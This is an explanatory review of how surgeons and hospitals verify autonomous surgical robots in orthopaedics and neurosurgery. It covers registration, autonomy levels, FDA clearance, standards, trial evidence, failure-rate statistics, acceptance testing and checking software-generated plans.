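# How surgeons check autonomous robots in orthopaedic surgery and neurosurgery

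## How a surgical robot senses, plans and moves, and where the surgeon checks it

Surgical robots for bone and brain are motorised arms or hand tools that position, guide or drive an instrument according to a plan made on an image of the patient. Orthopaedic surgeons use them mostly to cut bone for artificial knees and hips and to direct screws into the spine. Neurosurgeons use them to aim electrodes and biopsy needles at targets deep in the brain. Bone is well suited to robotic surgery because it is rigid and shows clearly on a scan, and the surgeon can decide beforehand where a cut or a screw should go. Mistakes can be serious, though, because bone cannot be put back once it is cut, and a spinal screw may pass within a few millimetres of a nerve.

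The surgeon is responsible for the result, however much of the work the robot does. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term human-centred assurance for the methods and interfaces by which surgeons monitor and verify a robot's work and intervene in it. It sorts these methods into sensing, thinking and acting, a scheme that engineers apply to robots in general. Sensing means locating the patient's anatomy and the instruments. Thinking, in surgery, is mostly planning. Acting means moving and applying force to tissue.

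Errors early in this sequence carry through to the later steps. If the system locates the bone two millimetres to the left of its true position, the cut will be two millimetres off even if the plan is good and the motors are precise. Current robots typically carry out their plans without independently checking that the plan correctly matches the patient's position, according to Cho and colleagues, so a matching error will affect the cut unless an alarm or a person catches it.

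### A knee replacement from scan to cut

In a total knee replacement, the surgeon removes the worn ends of the thigh bone and shin bone and fits metal and plastic surfaces in their place. This usually takes five flat cuts on the thigh bone and one on the shin bone. The angles and depths of these cuts determine whether the leg ends up straight and whether the ligaments pull evenly.

The robot needs a three-dimensional model of the bones. Davis and Haddad's *Robotic surgery in orthopaedics* describes three ways to get one: a CT scan or ordinary X-rays taken before the operation, or landmarks that the surgeon records on the exposed bone. With a CT scan, software or a technician traces the outline of each bone. The outline has to follow the real bone surface, and the surgeon can check it against the scan slices. The surgeon can also check the patient's name and the side of the operation.

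The next step is the plan, which sets the size of the implant and its position on the bone. Health Data Management's *Zimmer Biomet wants what happens after knee surgery to shape the next* (2026) describes the routine of Jonathan Vigdorchik, a knee surgeon and senior officer of the implant maker Zimmer Biomet. Vigdorchik reads the medical record, studies the X-rays, measures angles and sizes the implant, then enters information into the robot, some of it from a sheet of paper. If an angle were mistyped, the robot would accurately follow a wrong plan. The surgeon can catch the error by checking the plan on the robot's screen against the original measurements.

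In the operating room, the system has to locate the real knee. The surgeon fixes markers to the thigh bone and shin bone, and an infrared camera follows them. The surgeon then touches a series of points on the bone with a tracked pointer, and the software shifts and turns the model until it fits those points. This step, called registration, matches the anatomy on the table to the scan or model used for the plan. The camera then keeps tracking the markers, and the software treats each one as fixed to its bone. To check registration, the surgeon touches a recognisable landmark and checks that the pointer on the screen lands on the same spot. To check tracking, the surgeon returns during the operation to a reference point recorded earlier. If its position has changed, a marker has probably moved.

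The plan may still change after a correct registration. In a conference talk that Health Data Management reported, Vigdorchik said that the condition of the ligaments and the feel of the soft tissue can require changes even after careful planning. The surgeon bends and stresses the knee, looks at the gaps between the bones, and may move the planned cuts before making any.

During the cut, the saw must stay in the planned plane and stop short of the ligaments and vessels behind the knee. *Real-time intraoperative motion-following robotic assistance improves efficiency and accuracy in total knee* explains that most robotic workflows hold the leg rigid because leg movement could shift the bone out of line with the cutting guide. The surgeon watches both the blade and the screen. Afterwards, the surgeon lays a flat tracked plate on the cut surface to measure its angle and depth, then uses a trial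 implant to check how the joint moves before putting in the final one.

### A pedicle screw, and a brain electrode by contrast

Each vertebra has two pedicles, one on each side, which are short bridges of bone between its front block and the arch behind it. Screws through the pedicles anchor the rods that hold a damaged or unstable spine together. The spinal canal lies against the inner wall of the pedicle, and a nerve root runs just beneath the pedicle. Surgeons call it a breach when a drill or screw breaks through the wall.

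The plan gives each screw an entry point, a direction, a length and a diameter. Registration is harder than in the knee because the vertebrae move relative to one another, and the patient may have lain on their back for the scan but face down for the operation. The surgical team can take a new three-dimensional scan on the operating table, or take a few flat X-ray images and have software match them to the earlier CT, vertebra by vertebra. Cho and colleagues say that matching flat images to a three-dimensional scan is especially hard for people to check by eye.

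In the usual design, the robot then lines up a tube with the planned path and holds it there while the surgeon drills and places the screw through it. The hole can be wrong even when the arm is exactly on target, for example if the drill tip skids down a sloping bone surface or muscle pushes the tube aside. The surgeon can look at where the tube meets the bone, feel the walls of the hole with a thin probe, and take an X-ray or CT before closing. But the surgeon can't directly see the inner wall of the pedicle, which matters most, whereas in knee surgery the whole cut surface is visible.

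Surgeons can see and feel even less when placing an electrode in the brain. The surgeon uses an MRI scan to plan a straight path from the skull to the target, avoiding blood vessels, and clamps the head. A robot such as NeuroMate or ROSA ONE lines up a guide with that path, and the surgeon makes a small hole in the skull and advances the electrode to the calculated depth. The system registers to the skull or to markers on it, but the target lies in soft tissue. Once the skull is open, fluid can escape and the brain can sag, so the electrode can reach the planned point after the target has moved. The surgeon therefore has to check the position using electrical recordings from the tip, the patient's response to a test current, or a new scan. Some research tries to account for this movement during planning. Cho and colleagues cite work that combines predicted brain shift and uncertainty about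 the outlines of vessels and other structures into a single risk zone for the path to avoid.

### Verification and validation

All the checks so far are verification, meaning they test whether the robot's position, plan or motion is as intended. Validation means using tests and clinical evidence to establish whether the system does what patients and surgeons need.

RACER-Knee, a large British trial, compared conventional knee replacement with surgery assisted by Mako, a robotic arm made by the American company Stryker. The University of Warwick, whose clinical trials unit led the study, reported that robotic assistance was more precise, but that patients in both groups had similar recovery, mobility and pain a year after surgery. The robot carried out its plan, but the trial found no evidence in the first year that more precise cuts give patients a better knee. One-year results cannot settle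 how long the implants last. Even a robot with excellent trial results can have a loose marker during a particular operation, and the surgeon cannot detect that from published evidence.

### Who moves the tool

How much the surgeon has to check during the cut depends on whether the surgeon or the robot moves the tool. Most spine and brain robots, and some knee robots, only hold a guide. The arm sets a slot or tube at the planned angle and stays still while the surgeon uses an ordinary handheld saw or drill. The main check comes before the cut, when the surgeon confirms that the guide is in the right place.

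With Mako, the surgeon pushes a saw attached to the robot's arm, and the arm resists when the blade reaches the edge of the planned zone. That edge is a motion boundary, also called a virtual fixture or haptic boundary, and it exists only in the control software. Handheld tools can get a similar effect by pulling a spinning burr back into its sleeve when it strays outside the planned zone. Robots that leave the surgeon in control but confine the cutting to set boundaries are now the most widely adopted kind in knee replacement, according to *A historical journey through total knee arthroplasty*. The boundary gives the surgeon something more to check, because its position depends on registration.

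A robot can also cut by itself under the surgeon's supervision, which is called supervised autonomy. The surgeon approves the plan, registers the bone, starts the robot and then watches, ready to stop it. ROBODOC, one of the first orthopaedic robots, worked this way in the 1990s. The surgeon planned the shape of the bone, and the robot milled it with no active input from the surgeon. CASPAR, a German robot, did much the same at about the same time. Davis and Haddad attribute the slow uptake of these robots to their complexity and their inability to tell bone from soft tissue. A robot that can't tell the two apart will cut a tendon that lies across its planned path.

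Worry about this autonomy led engineers to develop the ACROBOT and the RIO arm, the forerunner of today's Mako, both of which had the surgeon guide the tool by hand again. Surgical robots have therefore not moved steadily from assistance to autonomy. ROBODOC's design also survived in its successor, TSolution One, which mills bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutter.

### Levels of autonomy

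Numbered scales are the usual way to describe how much a robot does alone. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed a six-level scale by analogy with the levels for self-driving cars. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, applied a closely related scale to robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. They screened 37,981 database records and found 49 separate robots, across all kinds of surgery, with clearances between 2015 and 2023. The table shows their counts beside the 2017 definitions.

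| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Robots found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's commands | Controls every movement | No such grade in the count |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restrains the tool | Keeps continuous control | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs a specific task by itself | Starts the task, monitors it, intervenes as needed | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates strategies and carries one out | Selects or approves a strategy | 3 |
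| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as a senior surgeon does a trainee | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Has no necessary part | 0 |

For the surgeon, the biggest step is from Level 1 to Level 2, which Yang and colleagues describe as a change from continuous to discrete control. At Level 2, the operator starts a task and steps in if something goes wrong, rather than steering throughout.

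Only two orthopaedic robots in the count were above Level 1: Think Surgical's TSolution One, at Level 3, and its handheld knee tool, TMINI, at Level 2. No spine or brain robot was above Level 1. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data accompanying only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at Level 3. The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to "robots" because, it says, the surgeon directly and continuously controls every cleared system. That description seems inconsistent with a machine that mills bone while the surgeon watches.

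The same robotic bone milling can fall at Level 2, 3 or 4, depending on whether the grader looks at the planning or the cutting. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at Level 3, partly because its software designs a plan for the individual patient. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 paper on data-driven operating rooms, puts supervised robotic bone milling at Level 4. But if the surgeon makes the plan and the robot only mills, Level 2 seems to fit the 2017 wording best.

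*Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, distinguishes automatic systems, which behave predictably and fail when conditions change too much, from autonomous ones, which can make a new plan. By that test, a robot milling a fixed cavity is automatic, however little the surgeon touches it. A single autonomy level doesn't show this difference. *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review of human factors in robotic surgery, recommends describing automation by function as well as level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, or acting. This is more useful to a surgeon deciding what to check.

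Several knee systems released since Lee and colleagues finished their count automate more of the decisions but leave the surgeon to operate the saw. An updated version of Zimmer Biomet's ROSA Knee, which the FDA cleared in late 2025, can automatically position the implant and balance the knee, according to Medical Design & Development's *FDA Clears Zimmer Biomet's Updated Knee Robotic Technology*. Becker's Spine Review's *Texas surgeons perform 1st US knee replacement with new robot* reports that surgeons in Houston performed the first American knee replacement with AutoPlan, planning software used on the Velys robot, in August 2026. Stryker launched a handheld robotic saw in July 2026 that includes planning during the operation, according to Cortigiano (2026) in *Stryker debuts handheld robotic platform for knee replacements*. The clearest move towards autonomous cutting is the mBôs knee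 robot. Its semi-autonomous version gained FDA clearance in March 2025, according to its owner Zimmer Biomet (2025), and its fully autonomous version made its first saw cuts in a patient in India that July, MedTech Dive reported.

Cho and colleagues judge that engineers have put far more effort into what robots can do than into how surgeons can check them. Their short narrative review does not count studies on either side and draws partly on the team's own experiments, so it is better evidence that the imbalance exists than of how large it is. Surgeons already have working safeguards for the acting stage, such as motion boundaries. For planning, methods that would explain an AI system's recommendation or flag its uncertainty are still largely concepts that nobody has built into current surgical robots.

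In most current systems, Cho and colleagues note, the surgeon still has to turn an AI recommendation into a robot command by hand. This is slow, and Vigdorchik's sheet of paper shows how clumsy such handoffs can be, but it is also an almost accidental safeguard at the planning stage, because a person reads the numbers before the robot uses them. A system that passes the plan straight to the robot would need another point at which the surgeon has to check it.

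## Judging a robot's evidence before its first patient

A surgeon's checks in the operating room can catch a mistyped angle or a loose marker in one patient, but they come too late to show whether the robot's design is sound or whether an ordinary team can use it safely. A hospital committee has to judge both before buying the robot, usually from a regulator's clearance, a list of technical standards and studies that the manufacturer has chosen.

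### What an FDA clearance shows

Most surgical robots reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) process. To get clearance this way, the manufacturer must show that its robot is substantially equivalent to a similar device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must raise no new kind of safety question and leave the new device as safe and effective as the old one. Laboratory tests are often enough to show this. Approval is a separate and harder route, which the FDA reserves for the highest-risk devices and which generally takes clinical evidence. Surgical Robotics Technology's *FDA Approved Surgical Robots* uses "approved" in its title where "cleared" would be correct, but it accurately explains that clearance makes a robot legal to sell for its stated uses and does not guarantee better outcomes.

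A committee should read a robot's stated uses closely. The FDA (2024) cleared the handheld TMINI knee robot that November, only four weeks after receiving the application. It found the device equivalent "for the indications for use stated in the enclosure", meaning a specific list of operations and conditions. Lee and colleagues had already counted TMINI among the robots cleared by 2023, so this was a further clearance for a product already on the market. Because one product name can cover several clearances, a committee should ask for the number of the clearance that applies to the machine and software on offer.

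A cleared robot may have little published research to support it. In *Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Coste, Barbot and Chevalier examined ten marketed robots that combine AI with a surgeon's control, including Mako and ROSA Knee. Those sold in the United States had all been cleared through 510(k). Only six of the 30 studies they analysed involved more than one hospital, and they found no peer-reviewed papers on two of the robots. Seven of the ten manufacturers did not openly mention using AI, so a buyer might not know to ask how they had tested it. The sample is small and the search ended in April 2023, but the result fits Lee and colleagues' finding that fewer than half of cleared robots were accompanied by clinical data.

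European buyers can't count on seeing more. EU law requires manufacturers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class. Coste and colleagues note that most surgical robots are in lower classes.

### What the technical standards require

Manufacturers also list the standards they have followed. Some set requirements for the machine, and others for how the company works.

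| Standard | What it covers | What to ask the manufacturer for |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Safety of robotically assisted surgical equipment, including unintended movement and safe behaviour when a part fails | The declared accuracy, and what the arm does after a power cut or sensor fault |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Guidance on describing a device's degree of autonomy and allowing for it in design and risk analysis | A list of who monitors, proposes options, chooses and acts at each step |
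| ISO 14971 | A process for finding hazards, estimating and reducing risks, and watching for new ones after sale | The hazards identified for planning, registration and cutting, with the safeguard for each |
| IEC 62366-1 | Usability engineering: finding tasks where a user's mistake could cause harm, and testing the interface with typical users | The report of the final user test, including mistakes and near misses |

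Under IEC 80601-2-77, the manufacturer decides which functions the patient's safety depends on and how well they must perform, then tests the robot against those limits. The standard sets no single accuracy figure that every robot must reach. IEC TR 60601-4-1 is a technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements, so there is nothing for a company to pass. It still helps a committee because it breaks autonomy down by task. A robot may, for example, leave the choice of plan entirely to the surgeon but do all of the cutting.

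ISO 14971 lets manufacturers decide how much risk is acceptable. In its summary for the FDA on the mBôs knee robot, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, Monogram Technologies reports that its risk assessment conformed to the standard and that the remaining risk was acceptable, but it doesn't name the hazards or the threshold. The full risk file would be more informative. Under the standard, designers should first try to remove a hazard, then add a protective device, and rely on warnings and training only for the risk that is left. If the only safeguard against a marker moving during a cut is an instruction to the surgeon to check it, the manufacturer is relying on the hospital to catch the movement.

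User tests can miss errors because they involve few people. FDA guidance on human factors suggests at least 15 participants from each group of users. If one surgeon in ten would misread a certain screen, the chance that none of 15 surgeons misreads it is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. A test with no errors can therefore miss mistakes that will appear once hundreds of surgeons use the system.

### From plastic bones to registries

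Studies of a robot normally begin with a phantom, a plastic model whose dimensions the testers know exactly. They can repeat a cut many times and measure each result, which makes phantoms good for finding errors in the arm, camera or software. A phantom's surface is clean and nothing bleeds or moves, so registration is easier than in a patient. Cadaver studies add real anatomy and soft tissue, and the testers can measure the bone directly after cutting it, but these studies can't reproduce bleeding, muscle tone or the pressures of a full operating list.

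At both stages, a committee should look at more than the average error. If nine cuts are half a millimetre out and a tenth is five millimetres out, the average error is just under one millimetre, even though the tenth cut could injure someone. The useful figures are the largest error, the share of cuts outside a limit that the testers set beforehand, and the number of attempts they left out of the analysis. The committee should also check whether the test covered the whole workflow, including planning and registration, or only the robot's arm.

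The first operations on patients show whether the robot works amid blood, drapes and people walking in front of the camera, but without a comparison group they can't show that it works better than ordinary instruments. A randomised trial can, because it assigns patients to the robot by chance. Registries, which record joint replacements across a country or region, follow far more patients for far longer and can detect implants that fail after years. But surgeons choose which patients get the robot, and hospitals that can afford one may differ in other ways, so the robot may not have caused a difference seen in a registry. A registry that counts only repeat operations will also miss patients who are in pain but never have another operation.

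The IDEAL recommendations (idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term monitoring) set out this progression formally. Marcus and colleagues applied them to surgical robots in a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper, *The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics*, which UCLH (2024) describes as the work of 81 researchers from 12 countries. The University of Oxford's *New guidance published to aid researchers evaluating surgical robots* explains that stages 0 to 2a cover laboratory work and early clinical use, stages 2b and 3 cover comparison with other treatment, and stage 4 covers long-term monitoring and changes to the technology.

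At each stage, the recommendations cover the device, the clinician, the patient and the health system. A surgeon reading a paper on accuracy can easily overlook the last three. For clinicians, the recommendations include assessing the learning curve and whether the robot is as comfortable to operate as claimed. For patients, they include informed consent and who is responsible for an autonomous system's mistakes. The health system has to justify the cost, and the group wants hospitals to measure the environmental impact. The group also found that current evaluation methods are unlikely to keep up with AI and growing autonomy, so a robot could be evaluated exactly as the framework recommends without showing how its next version will behave.

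### Accuracy and patient outcomes in randomised trials

RACER-Knee, the British trial of the Mako arm, is a good model for measuring what patients notice. According to its published protocol, the trial aimed to recruit 332 patients, and its main outcome was the Forgotten Joint Score, a questionnaire on how often people are aware of their artificial joint in daily life. To keep patients and assessors from knowing who had had the robot, surgeons were to make sham cuts in the conventional group where the tracking markers would have gone. The University of Warwick found that robotic surgery was more precise but that recovery was similar at one year, a result that is hard to attribute to patients' expectations because of this blinding.

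Earlier trials of ROBODOC, which mills the bone by itself, had similar results. Song, Seon and colleagues (2013), in *Robotic-assisted TKA Reduces Postoperative Alignment Outliers and Improves Gap Balance*, randomised 100 patients. The leg ended up more than three degrees from the intended alignment in 24% of the conventional group and none of the robotic group, yet the two groups' function scores did not differ. *Does Robotic-assisted TKA Result in Better Outcome Scores or Long-Term Survivorship Than Conventional TKA?* (Kim, Yoon and Park, 2020) reported a much larger trial, with 700 patients in the robotic group and 706 in the conventional one. After an average of 13 years, function and pain did not differ between the groups, and about 98% of the implants in each had survived to 15 years. A single surgeon did all the operations, so the result may not apply to less experienced surgeons.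 The follow-up is still unusually long for a robot that cuts on its own, and the results suggest that autonomous milling can be about as safe and durable as conventional surgery without being better for the patient.

Accuracy is more directly linked to harm in spine surgery, but trials there have had conflicting results. In *Accuracy of Robot-Assisted Placement of Lumbar and Sacral Pedicle Screws* (2012), Ringel, Stüer and colleagues randomised 60 patients to the SpineAssist robot or freehand placement. About 93% of the freehand screws were well placed, compared with 85% of the robotic screws, and the team suspected that the robot's guide tube had slipped on the bone. In *Safety and Accuracy of Robot-Assisted Versus Fluoroscopy-Assisted Pedicle Screw Insertion* (2019), Han, Tian and colleagues tested a different robot, TiRobot, in a trial of 234 patients. About 95% of the robotic screws lay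 entirely within the bone, compared with 86% of those placed under X-ray guidance.

The two studies used different robots and different comparison methods, so their results don't cancel each other out. They show why a committee shouldn't accept a trial of one robot as evidence for another, or a trial of an early model as evidence for the current one. Both measured success mainly by the position of the screws on a scan. Many slightly misplaced screws cause no symptoms, so a difference of nine percentage points in placement accuracy probably means a much smaller difference in injuries.

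Trials of this size are too small to reveal much about uncommon harms. A trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to distinguish a 1% complication rate from a 2% rate at the usual levels of statistical significance and power. That is several times the size of the largest ROBODOC trial.

### The mBôs knee robot

Evidence for one version of a robot can easily seem to cover another, as with Monogram's mBôs system, a robotic arm with a saw. The FDA cleared it on 14 March 2025 with Mako as the predicate. According to the summary on Innolitics, the surgeon advances the cleared version's saw with a foot pedal and can pull it back by hand, while the arm keeps the blade on a straight path inside the planned cut. The surgeon runs the blade by using a force-sensitive hand trigger together with the pedal. The FDA has therefore cleared a semi-autonomous mode in which the surgeon drives each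 cut. Zimmer Biomet (2025) described the fully autonomous version separately, as still in development, when it announced its purchase of Monogram.

Monogram called the differences from Mako slight and wrote that they did not affect safety or effectiveness. With Mako, the surgeon pushes the saw and feels the bone's resistance. A surgeon who advances the saw with a pedal may feel less of it, so a committee could reasonably ask whether the user tests looked for any effect of this difference.

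The clearance seems to have been based on laboratory evidence. MedPath's *Monogram Technologies Advances mBôs TKA System Toward FDA Clearance* reports that the FDA put the application on hold in September 2024, and that its concerns included the need for clinical data. After a meeting that December, the company expected to respond without clinical data. The public summary lists nine kinds of test, including cut accuracy in cadavers, registration accuracy and the path of the blade, but gives no figures for any of them. According to the summary, all users, including Monogram's own representatives, completed the simulated operations successfully. The results are in Monogram's internal Design Verification and Validation Report, which a hospital negotiating a purchase could ask to see.

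A trial in India is testing the autonomous version. Monogram Technologies (2025) planned 102 knee replacements at several sites, with three months of follow-up, and did not mention a comparison group. A team in Ahmedabad carried out the first operation in July 2025, and MedTech Dive reported that Monogram's founder called it "flawless". A founder's account of one good operation is almost no evidence of how often the robot will fail.

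| | Version the FDA cleared | Version in the Indian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who advances the saw | The surgeon, with a foot pedal | The robot, hands-free |
| Implant | Monogram's mPress | Consensus CKS |
| Public evidence | Types of laboratory and cadaver test, without figures | First operation reported; no trial results |
| Status in 2026 | Launch expected in 2027 | Enrolment complete by April |

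The trial was fully enrolled by 28 April, when Zimmer Biomet (2026) published its first-quarter results. Three-month visits should have ended around midsummer, but no trial results seem to have appeared by early December. The trial's results will cover hands-free cutting with a different implant and, judging by the plan, with Monogram's full-time staff supporting the surgeons, so they may not apply to a hospital using the pedal-driven version without that support. Three months is long enough to find wound problems, early infections and gross alignment errors, but too short to find implants that work loose.

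Buyers in 2027 may face another combination of robot and implant. Zimmer Biomet (2025) planned to sell the semi-autonomous robot with its own implants, but the March 2025 clearance names only Monogram's. A committee would need to see a clearance that covers the new pairing. As of this September, Zimmer Biomet (2026) still expected the launch in 2027.

Surgeons also need to check which version of a robot a company announcement describes. Zimmer Biomet said in 2025 that it expected to become the first and only orthopaedic company to offer a fully autonomous robot, although TSolution One already mills bone by itself and has FDA clearance. The new feature of mBôs is autonomous cutting with a saw. Monogram's former shareholders can also earn up to $12.37 more a share if the technology reaches certain development, regulatory and sales milestones by 2030. Such payments are common when one company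 buys another, but they are a good reason to want results from people with no stake in them.

In November 2026 Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced what it called a new technology category, Surgeon-Guided Autonomy. The company plans to link preparation, supervised robotic assistance and recovery data, an approach one executive described as "transfer the burden, never the judgment". Health Data Management noted that the presentation set out a design goal and did not show that any single system can do all of this today. It also suggested judging a future product by whether the robot can recognise that an operation has departed from its plan and give the surgeon a clear chance to step in. This is a good test, and a committee could ask any manufacturer to demonstrate that its robot passes.

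### How many cases without a failure are enough

Suppose the Indian trial reports no serious robot failure in any of its 102 operations. The robot could still fail in nearly 3% of cases. If the true failure rate is *p* and each operation is independent of the others, the chance of *n* operations in a row without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

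*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 102 operations without an event, this gives an upper limit of 2.9% on the true rate. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no events in 102 operations would be less than one in twenty. Dividing three by the number of operations gives a good approximation of this limit, except in very small samples.

By the same formula, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 operations with no failures, or roughly 4,700 with one. In a trial of 102 patients, a failure that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of occurring even once. A failure that affects 1 in 100 would be absent from more than a third of such trials.

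These figures are optimistic, because operations are not really independent. A software fault that appears only with severely deformed knees could be absent from thousands of routine cases but occur repeatedly at a hospital that specialises in deformity. The count also depends on what the investigators call a failure. The robot has failed if the surgeon notices a bad registration and finishes with ordinary instruments, but the patient may be unharmed and the investigators may report no complications.

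Committees should ask specifically for those interrupted cases. They are more common than injuries, so even a small trial can measure how often they happen. If surgeons had to abandon the robot in 5 of 102 operations, the true rate would probably lie between about 1.6% and 11%. That range is wide, but it would still give a hospital reason to keep a full set of manual instruments ready and a team that still knows how to use them. Injury reports sent to regulators can add warnings from many more operations, though they rarely include a reliable count of those operations.

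The formula applies to bench tests too. A manufacturer needs 59 consecutive cuts within a limit to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of cuts fall within it. A demonstration on three plastic knees can show how the robot works but is too small to establish its accuracy.

### The hospital's own tests and training

A hospital's acceptance test checks whether its robot arrived undamaged, works in the operating room where it will be used and does what the manufacturer promised. The hospital can't repeat the manufacturer's test programme and doesn't need to. Its engineers and surgeons should agree on the pass limits before they start testing, or they will be tempted to accept whatever they measure.

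The first part can use a rigid phantom with points at known positions. ASTM F2554, a standard for measuring the positional accuracy of computer-assisted surgical systems, describes such a test. The team measures the points with the arm in several poses and the camera where staff will actually put it, since errors often grow towards the edge of the camera's view. The second part is a complete rehearsal on a plastic bone, from importing the scan to measuring the finished cut. This can expose faults that would not show up in the arm's accuracy test, such as a hospital scanner setting that the planning software handles badly.

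The team should also cause faults on purpose. They can cover a marker, knock one loose, press the emergency stop, cut the power and try to load a plan for the opposite leg. For each fault, they record whether the robot stopped, what appeared on the screen and how long it took to resume work. The results are worth keeping as a baseline for later tests.

Training studies often measure how quickly surgeons become efficient with a robot. Vanlommel and colleagues (2021) put the initial learning curve for ROSA Knee at 6 to 11 cases, based on operating time. A surgeon can become fast with a robot without learning to notice when it is wrong, and routine cases give little practice at that because the robot is usually right. A better final exercise would include a plastic bone with a faulty registration that the trainee doesn't know about. Nurses and technicians need training too, since they may position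 the camera or be the first to see an alert. The team should also practise abandoning the robot halfway through a cut and finishing by hand.

For the first operations, it makes sense to choose patients with straightforward anatomy and have an experienced user present. The hospital should decide beforehand what would make it pause use of the robot, such as two failed registrations in the first ten cases, and record every such event from the first patient on.

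### What to test again after a software update

A robot can change after the hospital has accepted it. When the FDA cleared mBôs, MedTech Dive reported that Monogram Technologies planned to add recent cutting-system upgrades and other enhancements to the cleared device over the following months. Monogram had described a new cutting system as close to competitive with manual surgery on speed. A faster saw may heat the bone differently or leave less time to react, so surgeons can't assume that test results from the old saw still apply.

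In the United States, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it greatly alters the intended use. The manufacturer judges this first, and if it decides that no new 510(k) is needed, it records its reasons internally and can release the update. FDA clearance letters refer manufacturers to separate guidance on device and software changes, and the agency's quality rules require them to review and document design changes either way. The public database doesn't include these internal decisions, so a hospital has to ask the manufacturer for a description of the change, the reasons for not filing and the tests it repeated.

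A predetermined change control plan is another way to update a device without a new application each time. The manufacturer describes in advance the changes it intends to make, the new risks they may bring, how it will test the changes and what results will count as a pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes as long as it follows the plan. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. They suit improvements such as retraining the software that traces bones on a scan. A move from pedal-driven to hands-free cutting would be hard to fit into one, because it changes the surgeon's job as well as the software. Monogram's public summary for mBôs does not mention a plan.

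The hospital's own retests should cover whatever has changed. After an update to the software that traces bones, the team can run old scans through it and compare the outlines and proposed implant sizes with the earlier ones. If registration or tracking has changed, the team should take new measurements on the phantom. If the update affects the arm or saw, they should repeat the test cuts and the emergency stop. If the screen has been redesigned, the people who will use it should rehearse with it, because a familiar warning is easy to miss in a new place.

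Even a minor update can affect other parts of the system, so it is sensible to do a short run of the whole workflow on a plastic bone after each one. The hospital should also record the software version used in each operation. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a group of poor results began with an update, or whether 3,000 failure-free cases all used one version or were spread across ten, with only a few hundred on each.

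## Checking the surgical plan

Once a hospital starts using a robot, the surgeon has a new plan to check for every patient. The best time to find a mistake is before the operation, when correcting it takes only a few minutes.

### How software makes a plan

The software first labels each tiny block of the scan as thigh bone, shin bone, blood vessel and so on, a step called segmentation. The edges of the labelled regions become the outlines of a three-dimensional model. The software then finds landmarks on the model and uses them to calculate angles and distances. Based on these measurements, it proposes an implant size and cut planes for a knee, a position and size for each spinal screw, or a path from the skull to a target in the brain.

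Lambrechts, Wirix-Speetjens and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Based Patient-Specific Preoperative Planning Algorithm for Total Knee Arthroplasty*, list 14 settings in a knee plan: a size, three angles and three positions for each of the two main implant parts. Their software works from 26 landmarks, and a small error in one can affect the plan. For example, if two landmarks 80 mm apart set the implant's rotation and one is 2 mm out of place, the implant turns by about 1.4°.

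Each step depends on the one before, so it makes sense to check the plan in this order:

1. The patient's name and the side of the operation match the consent form and the mark on the skin.
2. The scan is recent enough that a fall, a growing tumour or another operation has not changed the anatomy, and it follows the manufacturer's instructions. For one knee robot, *Posterior Tibial Slope Is Highly Variable and Asymmetric in Asian Osteoarthritic Knees* describes scans of the hip, knee and ankle in slices 0.6 mm thick.
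3. The outlines follow the real edges of the bone, vessel or brain structure on the original slices.
4. The landmarks are in the right places, and the angles agree with those on an ordinary X-ray.
5. The proposed sizes, angles and depths are sensible for this patient.
6. The cut, screw or electrode stays clear of nerves, vessels and the edges of the bone.

The software calculates clearance from its own outlines, so the last check means little if the surgeon has skipped the third.

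### A knee plan with an outline 2 mm too large

A plan might call for a cut 8.5 mm deep across the end of the thigh bone, to fit an implant of that thickness. *Arthrofibrosis in Robotic Total Knee Arthroplasty* gives this figure for the implant used with Mako. The software measures the depth from the surface of its bone model. If that surface lies 2 mm outside the real bone, the saw will remove only 6.5 mm of bone. The implant will then stick out 2 mm further than the bone it replaces, and the knee will be too tight when straight.

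The final picture would still show the implant sitting neatly on the bone and a cut depth of 8.5 mm, because the software derives both from the same wrong outline. The surgeon can see the fault on the scan slices, where the outline runs outside the bright edge of the bone. Touching the bone with a tracked pointer during surgery can also reveal it, but only if the tip goes through the cartilage, which CT shows poorly and which can be about 2 mm thick there. A pointer resting on the cartilage would seem to land exactly on the oversized outline.

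The surgeon may also notice the tightness when stressing the ligaments before the cut. Moving the cut 2 mm deeper would correct the depth, but a surgeon who attributed the tightness to the ligaments could miss that the same outline had also made the implant too large. An outline 2 mm too small is worse, because the saw would remove 10.5 mm of bone.

Automatic outlines are usually accurate on average and much less so at their worst point. *Fully automated workflow for designing patient-specific orthopaedic implants* reports a test on CT scans of 40 patients' legs. The typical error was 0.4 mm, but the largest error averaged 3 mm. The team excluded another patient because a bent leg had made the segmentation fail. The outlines scored 98.5% on the Dice score, a common measure of overlap:

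Dice = 2 × (volume inside both outlines) ÷ (volume of one + volume of the other)

The Dice score hardly changes when an error is confined to a small area. On a bone end of 150 cm³, an extra patch 2 cm square and 2 mm thick adds 0.8 cm³ and still leaves the score at 99.7%, but that patch could determine the depth of the cut. A manufacturer's figure for the largest error near the planned cuts would therefore be more useful to a surgeon than the Dice score.

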